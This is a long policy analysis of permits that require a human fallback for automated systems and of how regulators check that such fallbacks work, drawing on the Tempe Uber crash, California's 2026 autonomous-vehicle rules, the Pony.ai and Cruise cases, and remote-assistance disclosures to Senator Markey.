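# Regulatory permits conditioned on human fallback and how compliance is verified

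## What a human fallback condition is and what a regulator would have to check

Regulators often allow an automated system to operate only if a person is ready to take over from it, correct it or stop it. Such conditions exist in road transport, aviation, medicine and public administration. They all rest on the assumption that the person would intervene when needed.

The permit that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues for testing self-driving cars is a clear example of a human fallback condition. Under the standard permit in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a company may run a test car on public roads only with a trained safety driver (the rules use "test driver") in the driver's seat. The safety driver has to watch the road and the car and be able to take over the driving immediately. The department adopted the rules on April 28, 2026, and California DMV's *New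 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the most comprehensive in the nation. The company certifies to the department that each driver is competent and submits the driver's name and license number, along with an outline of its training course. None of these submissions includes an observation of a driver catching a car's mistake.

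A human fallback, such as a safety driver, is a person whose job is to take over, correct or stop an automated system when it fails or meets something it cannot handle. A fallback condition is a term of a permit, waiver, exemption or law that allows a system to operate only if a human fallback exists. A nominal fallback exists on paper but lacks the attention, time, information, authority or staffing to change what the system does. Examples include a driver watching a video and a careful, well-trained reviewer who has four seconds per case.

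*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The paper also separates two tasks that fallback conditions tend to conflate. In a handover, the person takes over after the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. In error detection, the system keeps operating without signaling a problem, and the person has to notice that its behavior is inadequate and decide whether to override it. Someone could be good at handovers and poor at error detection, so evidence that a person can do one is weak evidence that they can do the other.

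### Four legal forms

How much a regulator gets to see depends a good deal on the legal form of the condition. To test or deploy under a permit, an operator must file an application and get approval before it starts. The regulator can refuse, ask for more information or suspend the permit later. A waiver exempts a particular applicant from an existing rule in exchange for some other protection. Drone operators use waivers to depart from the ordinary flight rules, and the other protection is often a remote pilot. Waiver applicants also have to file information with the regulator, but it usually covers less.

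Some clinical software in the United States is exempt from the regulator's review because a clinician can check its recommendations. The exemption assumes that a competent clinician is present, but the developer need not file anything, so the regulator may know least about the human fallback in the cases where it relies on it most.

A general legal duty binds everyone in some class, whether or not they have asked for permission. The main example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints in full. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something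 similar. Most of these requirements concern people's abilities, which are harder to inspect than a product's features.

### Four human roles

Automation leaves an operator two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over, according to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (quoted in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*). Fallback conditions turn these into four roles.

A continuous monitor watches the system while it runs and steps in unprompted, as a safety driver does. A person on call does something else until the system sends a request for help. A driverless car's remote assistant, for example, gives the car information or advice from elsewhere but does not steer or brake it. A reviewer before the decision approves or rejects each output before it takes effect, like a physician who signs a software-drafted prescription. A reviewer after the decision looks at outputs that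 have already taken effect, often only a sample, and can undo some of the damage.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common three-part scheme for human oversight and describes a weakness in each role. People "in the loop", who approve every decision, start to rubber-stamp when the volume rises. People "on the loop", who monitor the system and handle exceptions, become less vigilant over time. People "over the loop", who set objectives and review aggregate results, notice harm to individuals late. The scheme has no obvious place for the person on call, who depends on the machine to detect a problem and request help. Even an alert remote assistant cannot help a car that does not detect its own error.

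### What has to hold for a fallback to work

For any of these people to rescue the system on a given occasion, five things must be true:

1. The person is present and assigned to this system, with few enough other duties to attend to it.
2. The person notices the problem, or the alarm that signals it.
3. There is enough time left, and enough information at hand, to work out what to do.
4. The person has the authority to act, and a control that works.
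5. The action is the right one.

If any of the five fails, the fallback fails. Write *p*₁ for the chance that the first holds, *p*₂ for the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on. The chance that the whole rescue succeeds is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, *P* is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so a person who does rather well at each step still lets through nearly one problem in four. At 90% per step, *P* is 59%. For *P* to reach 99%, each step has to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

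Steps are rarely equally reliable. If four of them each work 99% of the time and noticing works 50% of the time, the whole chain works 48% of the time, and making the other four perfect would raise that only to 50%. This is a problem for regulators because presence and formal authority are the easiest steps to document but probably not the usual weak ones, so documenting them fully can leave the chain's reliability almost unchanged.

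The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same logic with real data. Its method breaks a human action in a power plant into critical tasks, and each task into up to five mental functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. A task fails if any function it needs fails, and the action fails if any critical task fails. Analysts combine the error probabilities into one figure, *P*c, and separately estimate the probability that the crew runs out of time, *P*t. The overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t), so a 5% chance of error and a 10% chance of running out of time give 14.5%.

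The time term needs to be separate because a regulator who receives only a mean response time cannot tell how often a driver would take over too late. In an invented example, a driver has 8 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and needs 6 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The average margin is 2 seconds. But if both times follow a bell curve and vary independently, the margin also has a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and the driver is too late about 16% of the time.

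Nuclear engineers go further and rely on an operator only if the plant's design makes it possible for that person to act. A standard listed as GlobalSpec's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) sets minimum times that a plant's design must provide before a safety analysis may take credit for an operator's action. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, a plant document of almost a hundred pages, assesses whether operators could feasibly and reliably carry out the manual steps needed after a fire outside the control room. Its attachments include estimates of how fast the smoke detectors respond, plans of the fire areas and photographs of the equipment that an operator would have to work by hand.

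### Why attention is usually the weak step

Three findings from the psychology of automation bear on the second step, noticing. They overlap, but they call for different remedies.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It produces errors of omission, where the person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, and errors of commission, where the person follows bad advice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

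Automation complacency is the decline in monitoring that follows long experience with a system that rarely fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual working definition, in which a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than the task requires and performs worse as a result. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the effect appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention, and practice alone does not eliminate it. In one experiment that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

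People get worse at detecting occasional signals the longer they watch for them, even without automation. Norman Mackworth showed this in the laboratory in 1948, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. In Mackworth's studies, detection dropped robustly after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the drop, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

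That last result raises doubts about a rule that requires a test driver to have "situational awareness". Mackworth's evidence suggests that the length of a driver's shift, the breaks and the feedback the driver gets would matter more than such a rule, and a regulator can check all three.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. The watcher may become worse at telling signals from background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate think that several causes operate at once, in different proportions in different settings. People also seem to respond less often when signals are rarer, which matters particularly for fallbacks. In a 1969 experiment in which between 2% and 36% of displays contained a target, people detected a smaller share of the targets when targets were rarer. A safety driver may wait days for a real signal. The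 experiment did not test signals that rare, so the size of the effect on the road is a guess, but drivers probably also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer.

A human fallback can still be useful, but researchers disagree about how reliable human oversight is. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) argues that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, and that policies which assume they can create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues, 2024) finds the evidence mixed and points to cases in which operators did catch a machine's errors. On either reading, the existence of a fallback is weak evidence that it works, so someone has to check the particular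 case.

### Why good systems hide bad fallbacks

It is hard to verify that a human fallback works because it is used only when the system fails. A fleet that runs 100,000 hours a year and needs rescuing once every 10,000 hours would give the regulator ten cases a year. If the humans succeed in all ten, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence only that their true success rate is above about 74%. Showing with the same confidence that it is above 95% takes 59 successes in a row, or about six years of driving. Showing that it is above 99% takes 299, or about thirty years, and the company will have replaced the software and most of the drivers long before then.

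Better engineering makes the problem worse, because if the same fleet becomes ten times more reliable, it yields only one occasion a year and its drivers have more reason to relax. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites research finding that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. Overall risk may well still fall, because there are fewer failures to catch. But a low accident rate is then evidence about the machine, and a regulator can't use it to judge whether the person adds anything. One way around the shortage of occasions is a seeded test, in which someone inserts a known error into a reviewer's normal work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Such a test is harder to arrange on a public road than in an office.

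### Three moments at which a regulator can look

A regulator can examine a fallback when the operator applies for a permit, while the system operates, and after an incident. California does all three. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department reviews a description of the company's safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It then collects operating data monthly or quarterly, and it can demand information about particular incidents.

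At the application stage nothing has gone wrong yet, so the evidence consists mostly of plans, credentials and promises. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to assess human oversight at this point. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or the applicant can run a trial in which overseers watch the system for a set period while researchers count the errors they catch and the overrides they get right. Checklists are cheap, but an overseer can meet every item and still miss errors. Trials measure how well overseers perform, but they are expensive, and results from one setting may not carry over to another. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

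Operating records are biased toward cases in which the human fallback responded. The California DMV requires reports of when a test driver took over because the automated system had failed. If a driver misses a failure and no harm results, there is no takeover to report, and the lapse goes unrecorded unless another log captures it. A regulator therefore can't reliably calculate from takeover counts how often drivers respond when the system fails.

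After a crash or an injury, investigators can often reconstruct second by second who was there, where they were looking, when the hazard became visible, and how much time was left. This gives the most complete picture of a fallback, but it covers only one event, which investigators examined because the fallback had not prevented it.

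## Safety drivers in test cars: the Tempe crash and California's testing permit

A safety driver is about the simplest form of human fallback. One person sits in the driver's seat of one test car, watches the road, and can steer or brake when needed. This arrangement almost guarantees that someone is present with the authority and controls to intervene, so its success depends mainly on whether that person notices trouble in time. In March 2018, a test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its safety driver failed to notice the danger in time.

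### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The sequence of events comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, the car was on its second lap of a set test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was traveling up North Mill Avenue at 45 mph, on a dry road under street lights. A woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road where there was no crosswalk.

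The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. An in-car camera recorded the operator looking down for an extended period toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer left 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

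A car at 45 mph covers 66 feet a second, so the woman was roughly 350 feet away when the sensors detected her. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop from that speed in about 200 feet. Nobody can say exactly when an attentive driver would have seen her in the dark, but one who saw her two seconds after the sensors detected her would probably still have had room to stop. One second before impact, the car was about 60 feet from her, and most drivers travel farther than that at 45 mph before they touch the brake.

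The operator was present, had the authority and working controls to intervene, and probably had enough time. Of the five steps in a rescue, noticing was the one that failed. Her task was error detection rather than a handover, because she had to see for herself that a system which appeared to be running normally had misjudged what was in front of it.

Volvo equips the XC90 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which might have compensated for the operator's lapse. Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, told a Senate committee in *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019) that Uber had deactivated both without fully replacing what they could do. Once Uber's own system determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking was specified to handle, and the design ruled out emergency braking to reduce the impact. The design relied on the operator to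 intervene, although by then she had almost no time left.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, and attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed while impaired and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

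Two of Uber's management decisions are especially relevant to verifying a human fallback. Uber originally put two people in each test car but cut the crew to one in the autumn of 2017. Few people would look at a phone for a whole trip with a colleague in the next seat, although a second person does not guarantee attention, since automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Supervisors could also have used the in-car video to check how operators behaved on ordinary days, just as investigators later used it to see where the operator had been looking, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings for that purpose.

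### What the investigators wanted regulators to ask for

Arizona and 28 other states had policies on automated vehicles at the time, while the other 21 had no regulations on testing them. According to Sumwalt, Arizona had no process for reviewing the safety of an application before approving testing, and it had not created one in the 20 months after the crash.

Federal oversight was also thin. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had published guidance with 12 safety elements and invited developers to assess themselves against it. Developers did not have to submit their assessments, and NHTSA had no process for judging whether an assessment was adequate. The guidance encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the driver would be "reasonable and appropriate."

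Sumwalt suggested that the gap stems from the traditional division of regulation in the United States, where the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. In a test car, the computer and the person may share the driving, so neither regulator is clearly responsible for assessing whether the two work together.

The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every developer to submit an application with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and of "operator inattentiveness," and that a group of experts evaluate the application before the state issues a permit. It also recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments mandatory and check whether they provide for adequate monitoring of the operator's engagement. Both recommendations treat an inattentive safety driver as a predictable hazard that developers should plan for.

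### What California requires of a test driver

California already had a permit system when the Tempe crash happened, and it is now the most detailed one whose full text is easy to inspect. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies hold a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 30, 2025. A little under half of those miles were driverless, so roughly 5 million had a person in the seat.

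California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text of the April 2026 rules, sets out the steps for getting a testing permit. A company first tests its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it wants to use, and decides for itself that the cars are safe enough. It shows that it could pay $5 million in damages and enrolls in the state's Employer Pull Notice Program, which alerts employers to changes in their drivers' records. It then files an application that identifies each car and driver and describes the training course and the company's safety case. The basic fee of $3,600 covers up to 10 cars and 20 drivers.

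The department has ten business days to say whether the application is complete, then reviews its substance. If the company cannot fix a deficiency after a reasonable chance, the department must refuse the permit. A permit lasts two years.

The company certifies that each driver has held a valid license for the past three years, has no more than one violation point and was not at fault in a crash that injured or killed anyone. It also certifies that in the past ten years the driver has not been convicted of driving under the influence or had a license suspended for it. Finally, it certifies that the driver has finished the company's training course and gives the date. The department then issues the driver a permit, and a paper copy must be carried in the car.

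Most of these items are about who the driver is. Only a few are about what the driver does during a trip, and those produce the least evidence:

| Requirement | What the department receives | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness or active monitoring, with readiness to take over | Nothing routine | Attention during the drive |
| Obeying traffic law while the car drives itself | Nothing routine from the driver | Attention, indirectly |
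| Hours-of-service limits (heavy trucks only) | The company's certification | Attention, through fatigue |
| Drug and alcohol testing program (heavy trucks only) | The company's certification | Fitness on the day |
| License history | Name, license number, certification | Qualification |
| Driving-record alerts | Proof of enrollment | Qualification, kept up to date |
| Training | Course outline and completion dates | Qualification |

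An operator could meet every qualification requirement and still spend a whole trip looking at a phone. The requirements are useful, though, because a person with several recent violations is a poor choice for the job, and a company should learn of new violations through the driving-record alerts without waiting for the next renewal.

Of the listed qualifications, training might do the most to ensure that a qualified driver is also attentive. The course must include practice in recovering from hazardous situations and time behind the wheel with an experienced driver, who explains what the system can and cannot do. It must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology. The list does not mention automation complacency or how to stay attentive when the car has gone days without a mistake, and it does not require a final test. The same regulations require companies to train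 remote assistants and to assess whether they are ready for the task, but for safety drivers the company only has to certify that the course is complete.

The rules on fatigue are also uneven. A test driver in a truck of more than 10,000 pounds must follow the hours-of-service rules for commercial drivers. A company that uses remote drivers must describe how it assesses and reduces their fatigue. The rules for test drivers in ordinary cars contain neither requirement. But Mackworth's findings would support a limit on how long a driver monitors continuously, and an auditor could use trip logs to check compliance.

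The safety case could fill some of these gaps, and in a good application it probably does. It must cover operational safety and the company's risk management system, so a company might well describe how it supervises its drivers, but the department's list of core elements doesn't require this. The list has a detailed entry on remote operations, including response times, the data a remote assistant sees and how those data support awareness, but that entry applies only to driverless cars. The list has no matching entry for the safety driver. The nearest entry covers safety-relevant interactions between people and the machine, under which the description "may include" the interface.

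The department also reduced the safety case requirements during the rulemaking. According to the California DMV's statement of reasons, a company must describe how its evidence supports the case but need not submit all of the evidence, which can be technical and voluminous. The department dropped a proposal that companies send a revised version within ten business days of any material change, after commenters complained that "material" was unclear. It can still ask for an updated description, but a company that cut its crews from two people to one during a permit, as Uber did, would not have to submit a new safety case because of that change.

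The NTSB wanted Arizona to require companies to apply before testing, and to review each application for a specific plan to deal with inattentive operators. California requires an application, reviews it before any testing starts, and may consult outside experts, but a company can comply without writing such a plan.

### How the wording on attention changed

The rules directly require safety drivers to pay attention, and the California DMV rewrote that requirement in 2026. Its January draft shows the deleted words beside the new ones, and a comparison with the adopted text shows two changes that may matter.

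The old rule required a test driver either to drive by hand or to actively monitor the car and be able to take over at once. Under the new rule, the driver either "has situational awareness" of the system and the car in relation to their surroundings, or is actively monitoring and able to take over. Both new options are ways of supervising, and on a literal reading a driver who is aware of the situation without actively monitoring it would comply. Awareness is also harder to check than active monitoring, because a camera can record where a driver is looking but not how well the driver understands the scene.

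The other change is in the list of prohibitions. The old text prohibited operation unless the driver was in the seat, monitoring, and able to take over in a failure or emergency. The adopted text prohibits it unless the driver is in the seat and "tasked with supervising" the vehicle. A company can satisfy that by assigning someone to supervise, as Uber had done with its operator.

These changes may matter less than they seem to, because the definition of a test driver still includes monitoring and readiness to take over. The California DMV said it amended the definition to emphasize how critical that role is, so it probably did not intend to loosen the rules. Still, the wording that binds the company now describes an assignment rather than conduct, and the company's lawyers could use that difference after a crash.

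### Pony.ai and the violations found at renewal

According to the California State Assembly, the department has taken action against only two companies since it first allowed testing, Cruise and Pony.ai. The action against Cruise concerned its driverless cars. The Pony.ai case is the clearest example of California enforcing the conditions on safety drivers.

In October 2021, a Pony.ai car with no safety driver hit a center divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after a rounding error led its driving system to shut down. The department suspended the company's driverless testing. Even a safety driver would have struggled to take over in that time, which was less than half the time available in Tempe.

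Pony.ai could still test with drivers until May 2022, when the California DMV revoked its permit, which covered 71 drivers and 41 cars. While reviewing the company's application to renew the permit, the DMV had found traffic violations on the records of drivers working under it. Pony.ai got permission to test with drivers again by the end of the year.

The revocation shows that the department will take 41 cars off the road over a human fallback condition. This was the condition the department was best placed to check, because it keeps the driving records itself. It found the violations at renewal, which suggests that the company had not adequately monitored its drivers before then, as it was required to do. The 2026 rules require each driver to stay eligible throughout the permit and the company to remove anyone who no longer is. The company also decides when that person has become eligible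 again.

None of this established how well the 71 drivers watched the road. Some drivers with violations may have been better monitors than some with clean records. The case is good evidence that California checks drivers' qualifications at least every two years, but it provides little evidence of how attentive the drivers are.

Under the old rules, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which is a drastic response to a moderate problem. It can now also reduce a company's fleet, hours or area of operation, or require a test driver or support staff in the car under certain conditions. If it learned that a company's lone drivers were inattentive, it could apparently order a second person back into the car.

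### What disengagement reports measured

Until 2026, the main operating data on test cars came from annual disengagement reports, in which each company with a testing permit reported how many miles its cars had driven in autonomous mode, how often that mode had been disengaged, and why. Under the old definition, as given by the California State Assembly, a disengagement counted if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control.

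It is tempting to divide the miles by the disengagements and treat the result as a safety score. But the count depends on at least three things: how often the system fails, how often the driver catches the failure, and how often the driver takes over as a precaution. Write *f* for failures per 1,000 miles, *c* for the share of them that drivers catch, and *a* for precautionary takeovers per 1,000 miles. If companies report every takeover, the rate is

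*D* = *f* × *c* + *a*.

In a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, Fleet A has a better system and careful drivers, while Fleet B has a worse system and drivers who miss half of its failures.

| Per 1,000 miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| System failures (*f*) | 1 | 2 |
| Share that drivers catch (*c*) | 95% | 50% |
| Precautionary takeovers (*a*) | 1 | 0.1 |
| All takeovers (*f* × *c* + *a*) | 1.95 | 1.10 |
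| Takeovers after a failure (*f* × *c*) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Failures that drivers miss | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Fleet B has the better disengagement rate even though its drivers miss 20 times as many failures, because Fleet A's drivers are more careful. The choice of roads distorts the comparison further. A company that tests on quiet, familiar streets will tend to have fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown, even if its software and drivers are no better. A company that wanted a good score also had a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over when in doubt, which would make testing less safe.

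### Why California replaced them

The April 2026 rules replaced the disengagement report with a monthly report to the California DMV of each time a test driver took over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure." This means a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. It includes cases where the system's performance is degraded. Companies also report their monthly miles and any hard braking by the automated system on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

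The department's main reason was that disengagements mixed failures with routine events. The California DMV said the old reports covered voluntary and precautionary deactivations and "did not provide meaningful safety insights." The industry was united against expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more directly connected to safety. Companies also wanted to avoid the burden of reporting deactivations unrelated to safety. The department agreed and adopted the measure that commenters had proposed.

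A regulator learns nothing when a driver switches to manual because the shift is ending. The new reports are monthly instead of annual, and they give the time and place of each event and explain its cause in plain language. The department can also demand up to 30 seconds of data on what the car's sensors were doing before the event. A company has to report a failure even if its simulations predict that nothing bad would have happened.

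The department's description of the old rule is slightly broader than the rule itself. The department says companies had to report any deactivation, including routine ones, but the definition that the Assembly quotes covered only technical failures and takeovers needed for safety. Companies had to judge which takeovers qualified, and they may have done so differently, which would explain much of the noise. If so, a clearer definition was another possible remedy.

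For checking the human fallback in particular, there are three objections to the replacement.

It removes *a* from the formula, leaving *f* × *c*. In the invented example, the two fleets now report nearly equal figures, 0.95 and 1.00, although one misses 20 times as many failures as the other.

The new reports also leave out precautionary takeovers, the part of the old data that was most informative about drivers. A precautionary takeover is weak evidence about the software, but it is some evidence that the driver was awake, looking ahead and willing to act. If a fleet's drivers almost never take over early, the software might be superb or the drivers might be bored, and a regulator would want to find out which. The old reports were a poor measure of whether drivers were attentive and ready to act, and the new ones are not designed to measure it.

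The third objection concerns the word "malfunction." If the operator in Tempe had been watching and had braked in time, the old definition would clearly have counted that as a disengagement, because safety required her to take over. Under the new one, the company would have to decide whether a system that was running as designed but responded wrongly to a pedestrian had malfunctioned. The department may well intend a broad reading, since it counts degraded performance as a failure and its list of causes includes the actions of other road users. But a narrow reading would leave out takeovers in which a person corrected a system that was running as designed, and those are the main reason to have a safety driver.

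The new reports may also give companies another reason to want few recorded failures. Before a company can test an ordinary car without a driver, it has to complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver, and its application has to include the system failures from the past year. A safety driver who catches a failure therefore adds to the record that the department will examine when the company applies to remove the driver. It is sensible for the department to examine these failures, but the driver who detects them works for the company that benefits from a short list.

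The reporting duty started in late August 2026 at the earliest, 120 days after the rules took effect. Companies have filed at most a few months of reports, so it is too soon to know how they interpret the definition.

### Checking attention directly

All of these reports leave out the driver. A system-failure report gives the date, location and cause. It does not have to include how long the driver took to respond, whether the car gave a warning or the driver spotted the problem unaided, or how long the driver had been on shift. After a collision, the department can demand sensor data and footage of what the car was tracking. The rules do not require a camera pointed at the driver, although investigators learned what had happened in Tempe from such a camera.

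Such a camera would make up for the shortage of real failures, because it would record throughout every trip whether the driver is looking at the road. Suppose a driver looks away for a dangerously long time in one minute out of 20. An auditor who spends an hour per driver watching 60 one-minute clips, picked at random from many trips, has about a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

Video may not reveal that a driver facing the road is thinking about something else, and drivers may reasonably object to constant recording. A company could choose flattering clips, so the department or an outside auditor would have to pick the times. Even so, Uber already had recordings of its drivers, and a summary of where drivers looked during randomly chosen minutes would bear more directly on what failed in Tempe, the driver's monitoring of the road, than anything California now collects.

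## Remote assistance for driverless cars in California and other states

After a company removes the safety driver, the human fallback consists mostly of remote assistants, who send the car guidance from an office that may be in another state or country. They cannot see the road directly, and each serves many cars. Unlike the safety driver in the Tempe crash, they are not expected to watch a car that is driving normally.

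### What a remote assistant sees and can order

At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the US market leader, the car's driving system sends an assistant a specific question, then uses or rejects the answer. In January 2026, one such question was whether a stopped school bus had its signals on. Assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They have to judge from what the car transmits, which Zoox, a rival, describes as visual and audio information. Waymo screens its assistants for color blindness and spatial recognition.

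According to the California State Assembly, the state's 2026 rules allow a remote assistant to help a car continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot handle, give it a new goal or task, or alert it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. Assistants must also be able to immobilize the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders' instructions. Anyone who does part of the driving in real time counts as a remote driver instead.

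Under the engineering standard behind these terms, a Level 4 car such as Waymo's is supposed to manage its own failures and stop safely without a person taking over. On this view, the remote assistant is mainly there to get the trip moving again. The power to immobilize a car is useful when a police officer asks for it or when a person spots a danger that the car has missed. The second case will be rare, because an assistant usually sees the scene only after the car has sent a request.

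### California's rules, from a link to a telephone line

California's first driverless rules, which took effect in April 2018, required a communication link that reported the car's location and status to a remote operator and let the operator and passengers talk to each other. An inspector can test the link in a minute, but the test does not show whether anyone will answer promptly, understand the scene or give the right advice.

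The April 2026 rules added requirements for remote assistants. A company must identify its assistants to the department, and must train and certify them for the work. Assistants also need a valid driver's license. The department told the Assembly's committee that a foreign license counts, so a company can use assistants who work abroad.

The rules are stricter for remote drivers. They must have held a license for three years and have no negligent-operator points, and the company must describe when remote driving may occur and how it assigns people to be available. A remote driver of a heavy truck may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. The rules set no such limit for remote drivers of ordinary cars, although California limits taxi drivers to 12 hours of driving in 24.

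These staffing descriptions and the response times in the safety case are the department's best evidence before approval that help would arrive in time. But they only describe a plan, and the rules set no minimum number of assistants per car.

Once the cars are on the road, companies have to report immobilizations. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either from the seat or remotely. The company reports how many minutes the car stood there, how it tried to move the car before someone took manual control, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. It also reports whether several of its cars were immobilized at once.

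This is an improvement, because the department previously knew of such stops only from social media and the news. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) had to rely on 911 calls to describe the problem to another state regulator. It thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most calls came late at night, when few people were around to see a stalled car.

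But a stop counts as an immobilization only when remote assistance has failed to end it. The company has no immobilization to report if an assistant gets a car moving after 11 minutes, or if an assistant gives a wrong answer in two seconds and the car drives on. None of the other routine reports show how often cars request help, how long assistants take or how many of their answers are wrong.

The most specific performance standard covers how quickly companies answer emergency officials. Since July 1, 2026, a company must run a dedicated phone line for these officials whenever its driverless cars are on public roads. Staff who have situational awareness of the car must answer within 30 seconds. Officials near a car must be able to reach them just as quickly through a two-way device on the vehicle. Anyone at the department could test the phone line by calling it at night, but that would be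 weaker evidence of how the line performs during a citywide emergency, when it matters most.

The department relies on companies to forward complaints about their own traffic violations. A police officer who sees a driverless car break the law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must send to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. The police do not have to send the department a copy, so it could easily miss a notice that a company fails to forward. The notice carries no specified penalty.

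Texas regulates driverless cars more lightly. Under a 2025 law, companies have needed state authorization since May 2026 to run them commercially. A company attests that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition unaided, and files a plan for first responders. The law is mostly about the vehicle and sets no staffing level for remote assistants.

### Cruise and the paused video

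In August 2023, days after General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise won approval to operate commercially around the clock, its cars stalled at intersections, blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire truck. The California DMV negotiated with Cruise instead of suspending its permit, and the company voluntarily halved its fleet.

On October 2 a human driver struck a pedestrian and fled. The impact sent the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then moved off, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet.

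Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in a few seconds. To prevent the dragging, a remote assistant would have had to be watching the scene already, or to receive a request, understand it and order the car to stay put before it moved. This will rarely happen in a system where the car initiates contact, because the car requests help only when its software registers uncertainty about its next move. A company could program its cars to stay still after any collision with a person until an assistant has looked at the cameras. The assistant would then have time to decide whether the car should move, but the car would block a lane for longer.

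Cruise's account of the crash also counted against it. According to the California State Assembly, the department acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing. It never regained permission to run driverless cars, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

The Tempe footage gave investigators an unusually full record of what a safety driver did. Cruise's footage could have done the same for a driverless car, but the company controlled the playback. The department can now act against a company that fails to respond to a preliminary request for information, and every permit holder must file crash reports in the federal format. These powers help when a company doesn't respond, but they help less when it provides a partial record, unless the department asks for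 the original data.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene.

They disclosed more about latency, the delay in the connection between a car and an assistant. The figures below are one-way delays in milliseconds, and a dash means Markey's report gives no figure.

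| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

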